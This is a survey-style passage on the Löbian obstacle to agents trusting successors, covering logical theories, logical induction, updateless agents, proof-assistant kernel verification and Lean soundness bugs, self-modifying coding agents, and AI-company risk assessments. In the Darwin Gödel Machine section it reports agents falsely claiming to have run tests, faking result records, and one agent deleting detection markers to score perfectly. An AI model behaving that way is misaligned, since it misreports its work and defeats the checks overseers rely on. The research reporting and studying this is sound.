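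The new criterion also does not remove the obstacle to building successors. It would let the parent build the successor after proving that "building it is safe" is provable, but the parent's argument fails before that point. At step 3, the parent knows only that if the successor performs some action, then T proves that the action is safe, and it still cannot draw a conclusion about the successor as a whole.

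Coherence about generalisations is the hardest of the four to satisfy. An agent using PA, for example, would know that it could prove, for each Goodstein sequence, that the sequence reaches zero, but it would not accept that they all do.

Weaver proves that this happens in every consistent theory that includes PA and has axioms a machine can list. Let S be any such theory. By the argument that made Artemov's selector proofs too easy to find, S proves that every instance of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable in S. If S were coherent in the required sense, it would also prove the general statement that no n codes such a proof. That statement expresses S's own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem S would be inconsistent.

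Taken strictly, then, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second demand is impossible to meet. The first is also impossible if each parent must prove the full soundness schema for a theory as strong as its own. Their technical repairs use weaker forms of trust.

### Weaver's rational actor

The demand for coherence resembles a puzzle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took from Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*. Weaver raised it in 2005 against Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte's well-known account of exactly how far predicativists can reason. Predicativists hold that sets have to be built up from below. According to Feferman and Schütte, they can establish every ordinal smaller than Γ₀, which is far larger than ε₀, but can't establish Γ₀ itself.

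Weaver's objection applies to any attempt to specify exactly which statements a rational actor would accept. Suppose we can show that the actor would accept every statement in some set. The actor should be able to see this too, and then accept something outside the set, for instance that the statements in it are consistent with each other, so the set was incomplete. If the set is complete, the actor must somehow accept each statement in it while being unable to accept them all together.

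Weaver admits that there may be reasons for this. If the set is infinite, a finitist actor may not recognise it as legitimate. The actor's language may be unable to express the claim that the statements are consistent. Some special limitation may prevent the actor from grasping all the statements at once. Or the actor may see that each statement has an acceptable proof, yet be unable to go on to accept every statement. Weaver finds it hard to imagine plausible beliefs that would have this effect.

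The last explanation looks especially weak in the predicativist's case. The ordinals below Γ₀ can be reached through an endless series of stages, and essentially the same argument leads from each stage to the next. Anyone who understands that argument and accepts mathematical induction should be able to conclude that all the stages can be reached, and therefore that Γ₀ can be too. Weaver thinks that those who deny this have never properly explained what stops the predicativist from drawing this conclusion.

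An agent that reasons in PA can establish that, for every starting number, there is a proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches zero. It still can't accept that all Goodstein sequences reach zero, because it has established only that the proofs exist. Induction would help the predicativist, but it gives this agent only the result it already has. A person in this position would probably decide to trust the proofs and accept the conclusion, but the agent's program has no step corresponding to this decision.

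## Weaker forms of trust between an agent and its successor

A parent can't prove the soundness of a theory as strong as its own, so designers have looked for something weaker that the parent can establish and that still gives it a good reason to build the successor.

### Trusting the next theory until set theory fails

The chain that started at PA+7 ended because each theory had one soundness schema fewer than the theory before it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also describes an endless sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which includes PA. It relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which nobody has found a contradiction. Besides the axioms of PA, Tₙ has an axiom of this form for each statement φ:

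- If no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

We again need the uniform version, which covers all actions at once. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove case by case that no number up to n codes such a proof. Tₙ therefore proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in Tₙ can then approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁, and because there is no last theory, the chain never has to stop.

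The theories stay consistent because the trust is conditional. If some number N coded a contradiction in ZFC, the extra axioms of T_N would have no effect, so T_N would be as safe as PA. The preceding theory's trust in T_N would then be justified, and so would each earlier theory's trust in its successor, back to T₀.

Unfortunately, the theories don't just allow for a contradiction in ZFC. They prove that there is one. Let C be the statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and suppose PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves C. Each Tₙ can then argue as follows:

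1. Either some number up to n codes a contradiction in ZFC, or none does.
2. If one does, C is true.
3. If none does, whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Tₙ₊₁ proves C, so C is true.
4. Either way, C is true.

So if PA proves that all the theories prove C, then they all prove C. PA also proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves unconditionally that all the theories prove C.

An agent using T₀ expects a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC to eventually find one, which is wrong if ZFC is consistent. Whether this matters depends on the agent's goal. Suppose the goal is that a certain accident never happens, and that we can compute whether it has happened by any given moment. If the agent proved that a plan would never lead to the accident, but the accident happened anyway, PA could verify that it happened and T₀ would be inconsistent. Such proofs are therefore reliable as long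 as T₀ is consistent. But if the goal is that a parcel eventually arrives, the agent may accept a machine that waits for a contradiction in ZFC before delivering it, and if ZFC is consistent, the parcel will never arrive.

### Safe for κ steps

Benja Fallenstein found a way for parent and successor to use the same theory, known as parametric polymorphism. The theory contains a symbol κ (kappa) for a natural number whose value it leaves open. Call the theory T_κ. Besides the axioms of PA, it has an axiom of this form for each property φ of numbers:

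- If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent may act only after proving in T_κ that its action is safe for the next κ steps. If building a successor takes one step, the parent can reason as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which anything could go wrong.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor acts only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
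3. The step spent building the successor is also safe, which makes κ steps in all.

The parent shows only that a one-step-shorter version of the successor's conclusion is true. The step that has already passed makes up the difference, so the parent can approve an exact copy of itself, and the copy can do the same.

We can trust T_κ because its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If the theorems are all true when κ is n, then the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems. An action that the agent has proved safe for κ steps is therefore safe for any number of steps, such as a million.

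The agent can't use this argument itself. T_κ cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, because its axioms would then yield its own soundness schema for statements that don't mention κ. The method also doesn't give the agent equal trust in outside provers. If another machine reports that T_κ proves an action safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. No time has passed to make up the missing step, so the action does not meet the agent's criterion.

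### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, keeps an ordinary theory and changes the definition of a safe successor. In the example, a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts as its successor another program whose source code it can read. The designer wants every program in every chain of accepted successors to take the chocolate.

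We can call a program good if every chain that starts with it has this property. A program that accepts successors it can prove good faces the Löbian obstacle, because to prove itself good it would need to prove that every provably good program is good.

Payor therefore defines a program as good in a new sense if it takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that are *provably* good in the new sense. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts exactly those successors can accept a copy of itself. To do so, it has to prove that every program it accepts is provably good in the new sense, which is trivial because it is defined to accept only such programs.

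The new definition refers to itself, but only within the scope of the word "provably", so Gödel's method can construct it. By Löb's theorem, all properties that fit the definition are provably equivalent. A commenter on the post realised this after worrying that programs using different properties would not trust each other.

The program now proves only that each successor it accepts will come with a proof, not that its descendants will take the chocolate. Someone who trusts the theory can follow these proofs down the chain, but an unsound theory can prove that a bad program is good. For example, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that every statement is provable. By the new definition, it therefore proves that a chocolate-taking program is good even if that program would accept a successor that refuses chocolate.

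Payor describes the idea as old and calls the result brittle. For example, the new program rejects a successor that accepts other programs when it has a proof that they are provably good. That successor would be just as safe if the theory is sound, but approving it requires inferring "provable" from "provably provable", which the theory doesn't allow in general.

### Acting on what is assertible

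Weaver adds to a theory the notion of an assertible statement, one for which there is a perfect rational justification. The axioms for this notion include:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, so is B.
- If "n has P" is assertible for every number n, then "every number has P" is assertible.

Weaver's system has no axiom that whatever is assertible is true. Such an axiom would imply that the conclusion of every proof is true, including proofs that relied on the axiom itself. The system also uses intuitionistic logic, so it does not assume the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility.

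These two restrictions keep the theory consistent even though it contains a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". Suppose L. Then L is assertible, by the first axiom, and also not assertible, by the equivalence. The theory therefore proves "not L", and hence that "not L" is assertible. If the theory could also infer truth from assertibility, it could infer from "not L" that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so the theory would be inconsistent.

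One further axiom states that the theory's other axioms are assertible. The theory can then prove, line by line, that every step of any proof is assertible, and therefore that all its theorems are. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

What Weaver calls the box rule moves the missing inference into the criterion for action. Whenever A permits the machine to act, "A is assertible" permits the same action. Suppose an agent knows that, for every starting number, there is a proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches zero. It can now conclude that each of these statements is assertible, and therefore that "all Goodstein sequences reach zero" is assertible. If that theorem would permit an action, the agent may act. The rule also covers the machine that had proved only "A is true or A is provable", since either alternative implies that A is assertible.

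The designer has to vouch for the soundness of the original theory. Weaver shows that if it is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. If the original theory is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would then permit whatever 0 = 1 permits.

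The box rule still doesn't let a parent build a successor that acts by itself. If the successor acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve the goal, the parent can infer only that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved. If the successor's criterion requires only assertibility, the parent can infer only that it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved. The parent's conclusion always has one more layer of assertibility than the successor's criterion requires.

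To let the chain continue, Weaver gives successive agents criteria with κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … layers, each number one less than the one before. No sequence of ordinary natural numbers can decrease forever, but any finite part of this one can exist, so the axioms describing it are consistent if the original theory is. All the agents then use the same theory. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, admits that the solution is nonstandard, and thinks the problem in its present form is unlikely to have a standard one. A simpler option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which turns it back into the assistant.

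### Agents that are unaware of some of their beliefs

Ahrenbach proposes giving up positive introspection, the principle that if you believe something, you believe that you believe it. This principle corresponds to D3, one of the conditions used to prove Löb's theorem.

The proposal follows from a survey of the usual logics of knowledge and belief. Logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema with "known" in place of "provable". The agent also knows the axioms. If the language allows self-referential sentences and the agent always knows what it knows, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including 0 = 1. This problem affects S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, Jaakko Hintikka's S4, and a system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

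Banning self-reference would take away a tool that game theorists already depend on. For example, a fact is common knowledge in a group if it is true and everyone in the group knows that it is common knowledge.

Ahrenbach's two replacement logics keep the axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs don't contradict each other. In place of positive introspection, one requires that an agent who believes something not also believe that it doesn't know it. The other requires only that the agent not know that it doesn't know it. A stronger condition, that agents believe they know whatever they believe, would bring positive introspection back, because knowing something implies believing it, and so these agents would also believe that they believe it.

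This change helps with belief. Smullyan's visitor to the island ran into a contradiction because she was always aware of her own beliefs, and an agent without that awareness need not complete her argument. But the change does not solve the problem with the axiom about knowledge. Whittle's argument against theories that prove their own soundness schema doesn't use D3, and it also works with "known" in place of "provable". Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived in the new logics, but they still become inconsistent once the language contains a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence".

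Giving up introspection would also be awkward for a program that searches for proofs, because PA's provability predicate satisfies D3, and a designer can't remove this property without changing what the predicate means.

### Trust as a matter of probability

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. A parent agent might be unable to prove that its successor's conclusions are true but still consider them very likely.

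To reason this way about mathematics, the parent needs probabilities for statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) shows how to assign them by treating probabilities as market prices. A statement's probability is the price in dollars of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement turns out true. A logical inductor sets these prices each day so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

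Logical inductors come to trust their later probabilities. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability of φ on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. The self-trust property is roughly

Pₙ(φ and P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p × Pₙ(P_f(n)(φ) > p),

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that goes to zero as n grows". (The exact theorem blurs the threshold p slightly, because φ could be a statement about whether its own probability will exceed p.)

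Suppose φ is an unproved statement, p is 0.9, and the inductor thinks there is a 40% chance that φ's probability will exceed 0.9 tomorrow. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so today the inductor should give a probability of at least about 0.36 to "φ is true, and tomorrow its probability will exceed 0.9". In other words, if it learned only that tomorrow's probability would exceed 0.9, it should give φ a probability of at least about 0.9.

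If it gave this combined statement a probability of only 0.2, a trader could make money. The trader buys a ticket for the combined statement for 20 cents and sells nine tenths of a ticket that pays a dollar if tomorrow's probability exceeds 0.9, receiving 36 cents. This leaves them 16 cents ahead. If tomorrow's probability does not exceed 0.9, neither ticket pays anything. If it does, they owe 90 cents, but the ticket they bought now pays a dollar if φ is true, so they can sell it for more than 90 cents. They keep at least 16 cents either way. If the inductor went on making such mistakes, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

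The inductor therefore has something like the missing step from "my later self accepts φ" to φ, but only with high probability and in the long run. It may be badly wrong on any particular day. In reply to a question about probabilistic trust, Payor points out that the guarantee still allows a finite amount of adversarial disturbance, and asks why we should think a given set of probabilities is sensible about the safety questions we care about. A parent about to build its first successor needs to answer that question before it builds, so a long-run guarantee is not enough.

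*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, remarks that heuristic estimators may avoid the theorem, as logical inductors do. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical question and some informal arguments and return an estimate, which further arguments could change. Since an estimate is never final, accepting one does not commit the estimator to the soundness of all its later conclusions. This is only a suggestion, and the paper leaves open whether an estimator with all the desired properties exists.

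### Agents with no wish to change

Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that the Löbian approach no longer seemed worth pursuing because probabilistic results looked strong enough and needed less suspicious solutions, and because an agent is better modelled as maximising expected value than as proving every action safe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues therefore require only that no available modification of the later self have higher expected utility than leaving it unchanged.

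Many agents fail even this test. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses you $10, and most decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that follows such a theory would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay.

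Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so it pays without rewriting itself. In a later version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. But they find the result unsatisfying because the agent has worked out all its future actions in advance, so it never has to trust a decision that it can't predict.

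Dai's original version makes each choice separately, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and doesn't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it will press red. It might then prefer to force its other choice to be green. A tiling theorem for this version must assume that such problems don't arise.

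The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* covers modifications that change what the agent does in just one other situation. For example, a robot might solder its circuits today so that tomorrow it takes the coast road. The argument that it would gain nothing goes as follows:

| | Step | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and taking the coast road tomorrow anyway. | Fairness |
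| 2 | This is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and a road tomorrow. | Meaning of "best" |
| 3 | The best combination is worth no more than acting well today and taking whichever road belongs to the best combination, without knowing which road that is. | Faith in its own maximising |
| 4 | That road is also the one the robot would choose by considering tomorrow's choice separately. | Coordination |
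| 5 | The robot knows that it will choose in this way, so it can leave the choice to its later self. | Knowledge of its own procedure |

Step 3 requires the robot to trust its future choice, much as a soundness schema would, although the argument contains no such schema and the robot doesn't have to predict which road it will take. Suppose the robot thinks the mountain road is worth 9 but expects only 8 from leaving the choice open, because it might miscalculate tomorrow. It would then want to solder the mountain road into its circuits. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the robot values its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

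An agent could satisfy the assumption if it had a coherent prior (consistent starting probabilities) and logical omniscience (knowledge of everything that follows from its beliefs), but no real program is logically omniscient.

Replacing the prior with a logical inductor's probabilities doesn't yet work, for two reasons. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also has to consider what it would do in each possible state of belief, but a sentence listing all the inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which the inductor has assigned a probability. Demski and colleagues describe a modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this second problem, and they conjecture that further conditions would give a more realistic theorem. According to Demski's writing notes from October 2025,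 Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate, though Demski's first informal proof of such a result was wrong.

### Replacing omniscience with learning

In 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakened the assumption in step 3. It allows the agent to undervalue its future choice by some amount, and proves that the agent then expects to gain at most that amount by modifying itself. The robot that expects 8 instead of 9 would expect to gain at most 1 by soldering.

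The agent then faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns how much each combination of actions is worth. Under further conditions, the average error over all rounds so far goes to zero, and so does the average preference for self-modification. The agent may also make errors in identifying the best action or predicting its own choices, and the paper shows that the average of these errors goes to zero too.

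The average error can go to zero even if large errors never stop. If the agent wanted to modify itself on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, it would have done so on only 4 of the first 1000 rounds, and the proportion would keep falling. A falling average is good enough when each mistake does little harm and doesn't affect later rounds, but it is much less reassuring if one modification can permanently remove a safeguard.

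The basic convergence theorem also requires that the agent's choice in one situation carry no information about its choice in the other, and that one action be best whatever happens in the other situation. The agent can do without the first requirement if the action it chooses does at least as well as any alternative, whatever it does in the other situation. It can learn to check this condition itself, but then it is sure to do well only among the arrangements that pass the check, which might not include the best one.

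An agent that explores needs neither condition, but it must try every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently, and the average reward from each combination must stay the same over time. Under the fairness assumption, it can learn the value of soldering by pretending to solder and then taking the coast road, so it never has to make an irreversible modification. An agent that acts only once cannot explore, and trying every combination is unwise if one of them is catastrophic.

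The results still cover only modifications that change a single future response and leave the agent's system of probabilities in place. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* acknowledges that a successor with its own logical inductor would have its own probabilities, so the argument would have to compare two systems. A parent that builds a separate machine to think faster than itself would face this problem.

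## Systems that work without a proof of their own soundness

The agents in these models do nothing when a proof is missing, but in practice people and programs go ahead without one. Mathematicians rely on proof-checking software that can't prove its own logic consistent, some programs rewrite their own code after a test, and AI developers use their current models to help build the next ones. In each case, something else has to take the place of the proof.

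### Checking HOL with HOL

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs people write in it. Its central part, the kernel, applies the rules of inference, and nothing counts as a theorem until the kernel has accepted it. The rest of the program can contain mistakes without producing a false theorem, as long as the kernel is correct. In HOL Light, an assistant for higher-order logic, the kernel is only about 400 lines of code.

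Anyone who believes a theorem because the kernel accepted it infers φ from "φ is provable", which the parent agent could not do. Users make this inference, so the proof assistant doesn't have to.

A proof assistant's logic might be inconsistent, or its code might fail to follow the logic. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) tries to rule out both problems using HOL Light itself. For the logic, it interprets every type of object as a set, shows that the axioms are then true and that the rules preserve truth, and concludes that no falsehood is provable.

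By Gödel's second theorem, HOL can't complete this argument for all of HOL. A model of the logic needs a single collection that can hold all of HOL's types, and HOL has no collection that big. HOL starts from the two truth values and an infinite type of individuals, and forms new types from the functions between existing ones. The functions from any infinite type to the truth values form a larger type, so no type is the largest.

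Harrison therefore proved two weaker results. The first is about HOL without the axiom that there are infinitely many individuals. Every type in the model of this reduced logic can be finite, so a single infinite type can contain them all, and HOL can prove the reduced logic consistent. The second is about the full logic, which HOL can prove consistent only if we add a further axiom that supplies a larger type.

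Harrison left out the rules for making definitions, which can also lead to contradictions. For example, we could derive one if a system let us define c as a number equal to c + 1. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, extended the soundness proof to definitions. They also proved that a version of the kernel written in the programming language CakeML follows the rules of the logic.

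This work is much better evidence that the kernel's code is correct than that HOL is consistent. A mistake in one line of the kernel will usually make it impossible to prove that the kernel follows the rules, and whoever attempts the proof will find out. But an inconsistent HOL would also prove its own soundness, and adding an axiom can't make it consistent, so the work should not reassure anyone who suspects that HOL is inconsistent.

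### A soundness principle in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, went further and implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a related assistant. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that there is a large cardinal, an infinity so big that the sets below it behave like a whole universe of sets.
2. Use those sets to build a model of HOL within HOL.
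3. Suppose φ is provable in HOL. HOL's rules are sound, so φ is true in the model.
4. Show that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. So φ is true.

The last step is necessary because, inside the model, a statement about natural numbers is about sets that represent those numbers. The assistant needs a proof, for the particular φ, that these sets match the original numbers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employed Fallenstein, says in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that Kumar had already shown that if set theory has a model within HOL, so does HOL itself. The 2015 paper derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

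The resulting principle has the same limit as PA+1. Assuming the large cardinal, HOL4 can infer φ from the existence of a proof in HOL, but not from the existence of a proof that also assumes the large cardinal. A parent with the extra axiom could therefore approve a successor that lacked it, but not a copy of itself. To help verify systems that modify themselves, Fallenstein and Kumar extend the principle by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. They show that working software can carry out reasoning that had previously existed only in theory, but someone still has to choose and believe the stronger axioms.

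### Lean and its bugs

Lean is a newer proof assistant based on dependent type theory. Mario Carneiro had shown that its logic is consistent if ZFC with axioms for certain large cardinals is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean and a version of ZFC with such cardinals prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. A theory's consistency is a statement about natural numbers, so moving from one system to the other can't produce the missing consistency proof.

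A bug in the kernel can make a proof assistant unsound even if its logic is consistent. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that Lean 3's kernel never had a known soundness bug, but that the developers introduced some when they added features to make Lean 4 faster. Carneiro responded by writing a second kernel in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and takes 20 to 50% longer than the original.

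Because Lean is also a language for proofs, people can prove theorems about this second kernel, though that work was far from finished when *Lean4Lean* appeared. Carneiro also reported a mistake in a lemma from the earlier work's proof that each expression has essentially one type. The consistency proof still holds because it can be done another way. But proving that the checker works correctly requires some form of the one-type result, which is now a conjecture.

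On 25 July 2026, a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false appeared online. The conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we will eventually reach 1. An AI system had helped to write the "disproof", and Lean's kernel accepted it.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained what had happened. A data type in Lean can have a parameter that its contents never use. When one such type occurred inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary type without the unused parameter, so it never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. One could prove anything by putting a meaningless expression there. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", and the developers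 wrote a fix within an hour of his report.

Lean's users could also have checked the disproof with nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, but a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it too. Nanoda examined the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which the expression used in the disproof also exploited. Carneiro's kernel had the same fault as the official one because it had copied the official treatment of these types, and the proof of its correctness did not yet cover them.

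Suppose two checkers each miss one false proof in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. This estimate becomes unreliable if code was copied from one checker to the other, or if someone builds a proof to exploit flaws in both.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. He compared storing whole proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down.

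De Moura's account, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in the kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught every one. This shows that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses, but because Selsam was searching for faults, it doesn't show that second checkers have often saved mathematicians from false theorems.

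Some of the other bugs were less serious. A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's release notes (2026) described a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had easier ways to get a bad proof accepted.

In slides from 2006, Harrison wrote that such bugs do happen but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results, and that mistakes in stating the problem are more likely. This was reasonable when people wrote the proofs, since a mathematician working on the Collatz conjecture is unlikely to exploit an unused parameter by accident. But a program that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find the bug before it finds a proof. Whether Harrison's view is reasonable therefore depends on how people look for proofs, as well as on how often the checker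 errs.

De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a fault in the program, not in the theory behind it. Even a proof that Lean's logic is consistent would not have prevented it, so the bug was also unrelated to the limits that Gödel and Löb discovered.

### Kernels with consistency proofs

In October 2026 the Lean developers released four kernels in addition to the official one. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the kernel and its proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

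The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a model in set theory. This rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction. The proof avoids conflict with Gödel's theorem by assuming that the set theory is consistent. The verified kernel is still fast and can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so there is some circularity. If the official kernel could be made to accept anything, it could also accept a false proof that con-leche was consistent. This circularity is less worrying than that of the argument for affirming the consequent, which uses the bad rule in its last two steps. Most kernel bugs affect only unusual proofs, and a bug doesn't undermine a proof that doesn't trigger it. Anyone can also recheck the proof with a different kernel. This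 seems worthwhile, since an AI system wrote the proof and another AI-assisted proof had exploited a bug only months before.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler to turn it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust, and proved that the translation carries out the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's compiler too, so running both versions gives some protection against such bugs.

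Faults can also occur outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean displaying blue check marks beside an implausibly short proof of the theorem. The cause was an error in a function that extracts part of a string of text, which a proof of the kernel's correctness would not cover.

The developers of Lean thus rely on proofs that depend on set theory, kernels written by different people in different languages, and a record of finding and repairing bugs. Each kind of evidence covers some mistakes that the others would miss, though none is a proof from no assumptions. Together they also let people accept proofs they could never read, such as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which de Moura puts at over 13 million lines.

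### Programs that rewrite themselves

People decide whether to trust a proof checker's result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must itself decide whether to change its code. *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial program and the utility it is trying to obtain. Part of the program searches systematically for a proof that some rewrite of the code is useful, and the rewrite may also replace the search procedure.

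The machine must prove not only that the new program is better than the old one, but also that switching now is better than continuing to search for a still better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement when it would have done better to wait. This guarantee covers only improvements whose usefulness is provable from the machine's axioms and, as Fallenstein and Soares objected, there may be none.

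No one built a practical Gödel machine in the years that followed. Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced the proof with a test. The program starts from a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Those with higher scores and fewer offspring have a better chance.
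2. Let the parent modify a copy of its own software to produce a child.
3. Give the child programming tasks from a benchmark and record its score.
4. If the child works and can still edit code, add it to the archive. Otherwise discard it.

The language model stays the same throughout, so all the improvement comes from changes to the surrounding software. For example, the agents acquired better editing tools and began to compare several attempted solutions before choosing one. Their score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

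The archive matters because a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to a good design later. A Gödel machine would need to prove in advance that such a change was worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine can try it without that proof, since it keeps the earlier agents and can go back to them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the tests could be misleading. Some agents claimed to have tested their code when they had not, and even faked records of the results. The researchers added markers to the agents' records to detect these false claims, and asked the system to improve its score on this check. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the false claims undetected.

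A proof might not have prevented this. If the stated goal is a high score on the detector, a Gödel machine could correctly prove that removing the markers achieves it. Harrison's warning about misstating the problem applies here too. Tests are also limited to the cases someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every case.

Testing also requires trials that do little damage. The agent with two registers could not safely find out about 3 and 5 by writing them, because it would lose 1000 points in the attempt. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, where a bad child could do little more than waste computing time. They also kept the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed, so no agent could rewrite it to approve its own descendants.

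Later systems have relaxed some of these choices. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, not just how well the agent itself performs. This is closer to what the parent in the tiling problem needed to know, although the machine has to estimate it from the descendants it has already produced. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two further systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit their own procedure for self-modification. This gives them more ways to improve, but a bad change can also affect how they make every later change.

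### Successors at AI companies

AI developers also use current models in the research that produces new ones. Nobody has a proof that the new models will be safe, or even an agreed formal statement of what such a proof would have to show. Developers rely on tests before release and on monitoring afterwards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the resulting argument. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser problems. The support comes partly from experience with earlier models, which is an inductive argument of the kind Hume discussed. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can find mistakes but might itself be affected by a fault that Claude shares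 with the models under assessment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the adequacy of the safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

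This is a serious weakness if each model helps to build a more capable one. Confidence based on the models' limited ability disappears as they improve, even if every earlier judgement was correct. The grounds for approval may run out, as they do in the chain of agents that started at PA+7, though for a different reason.

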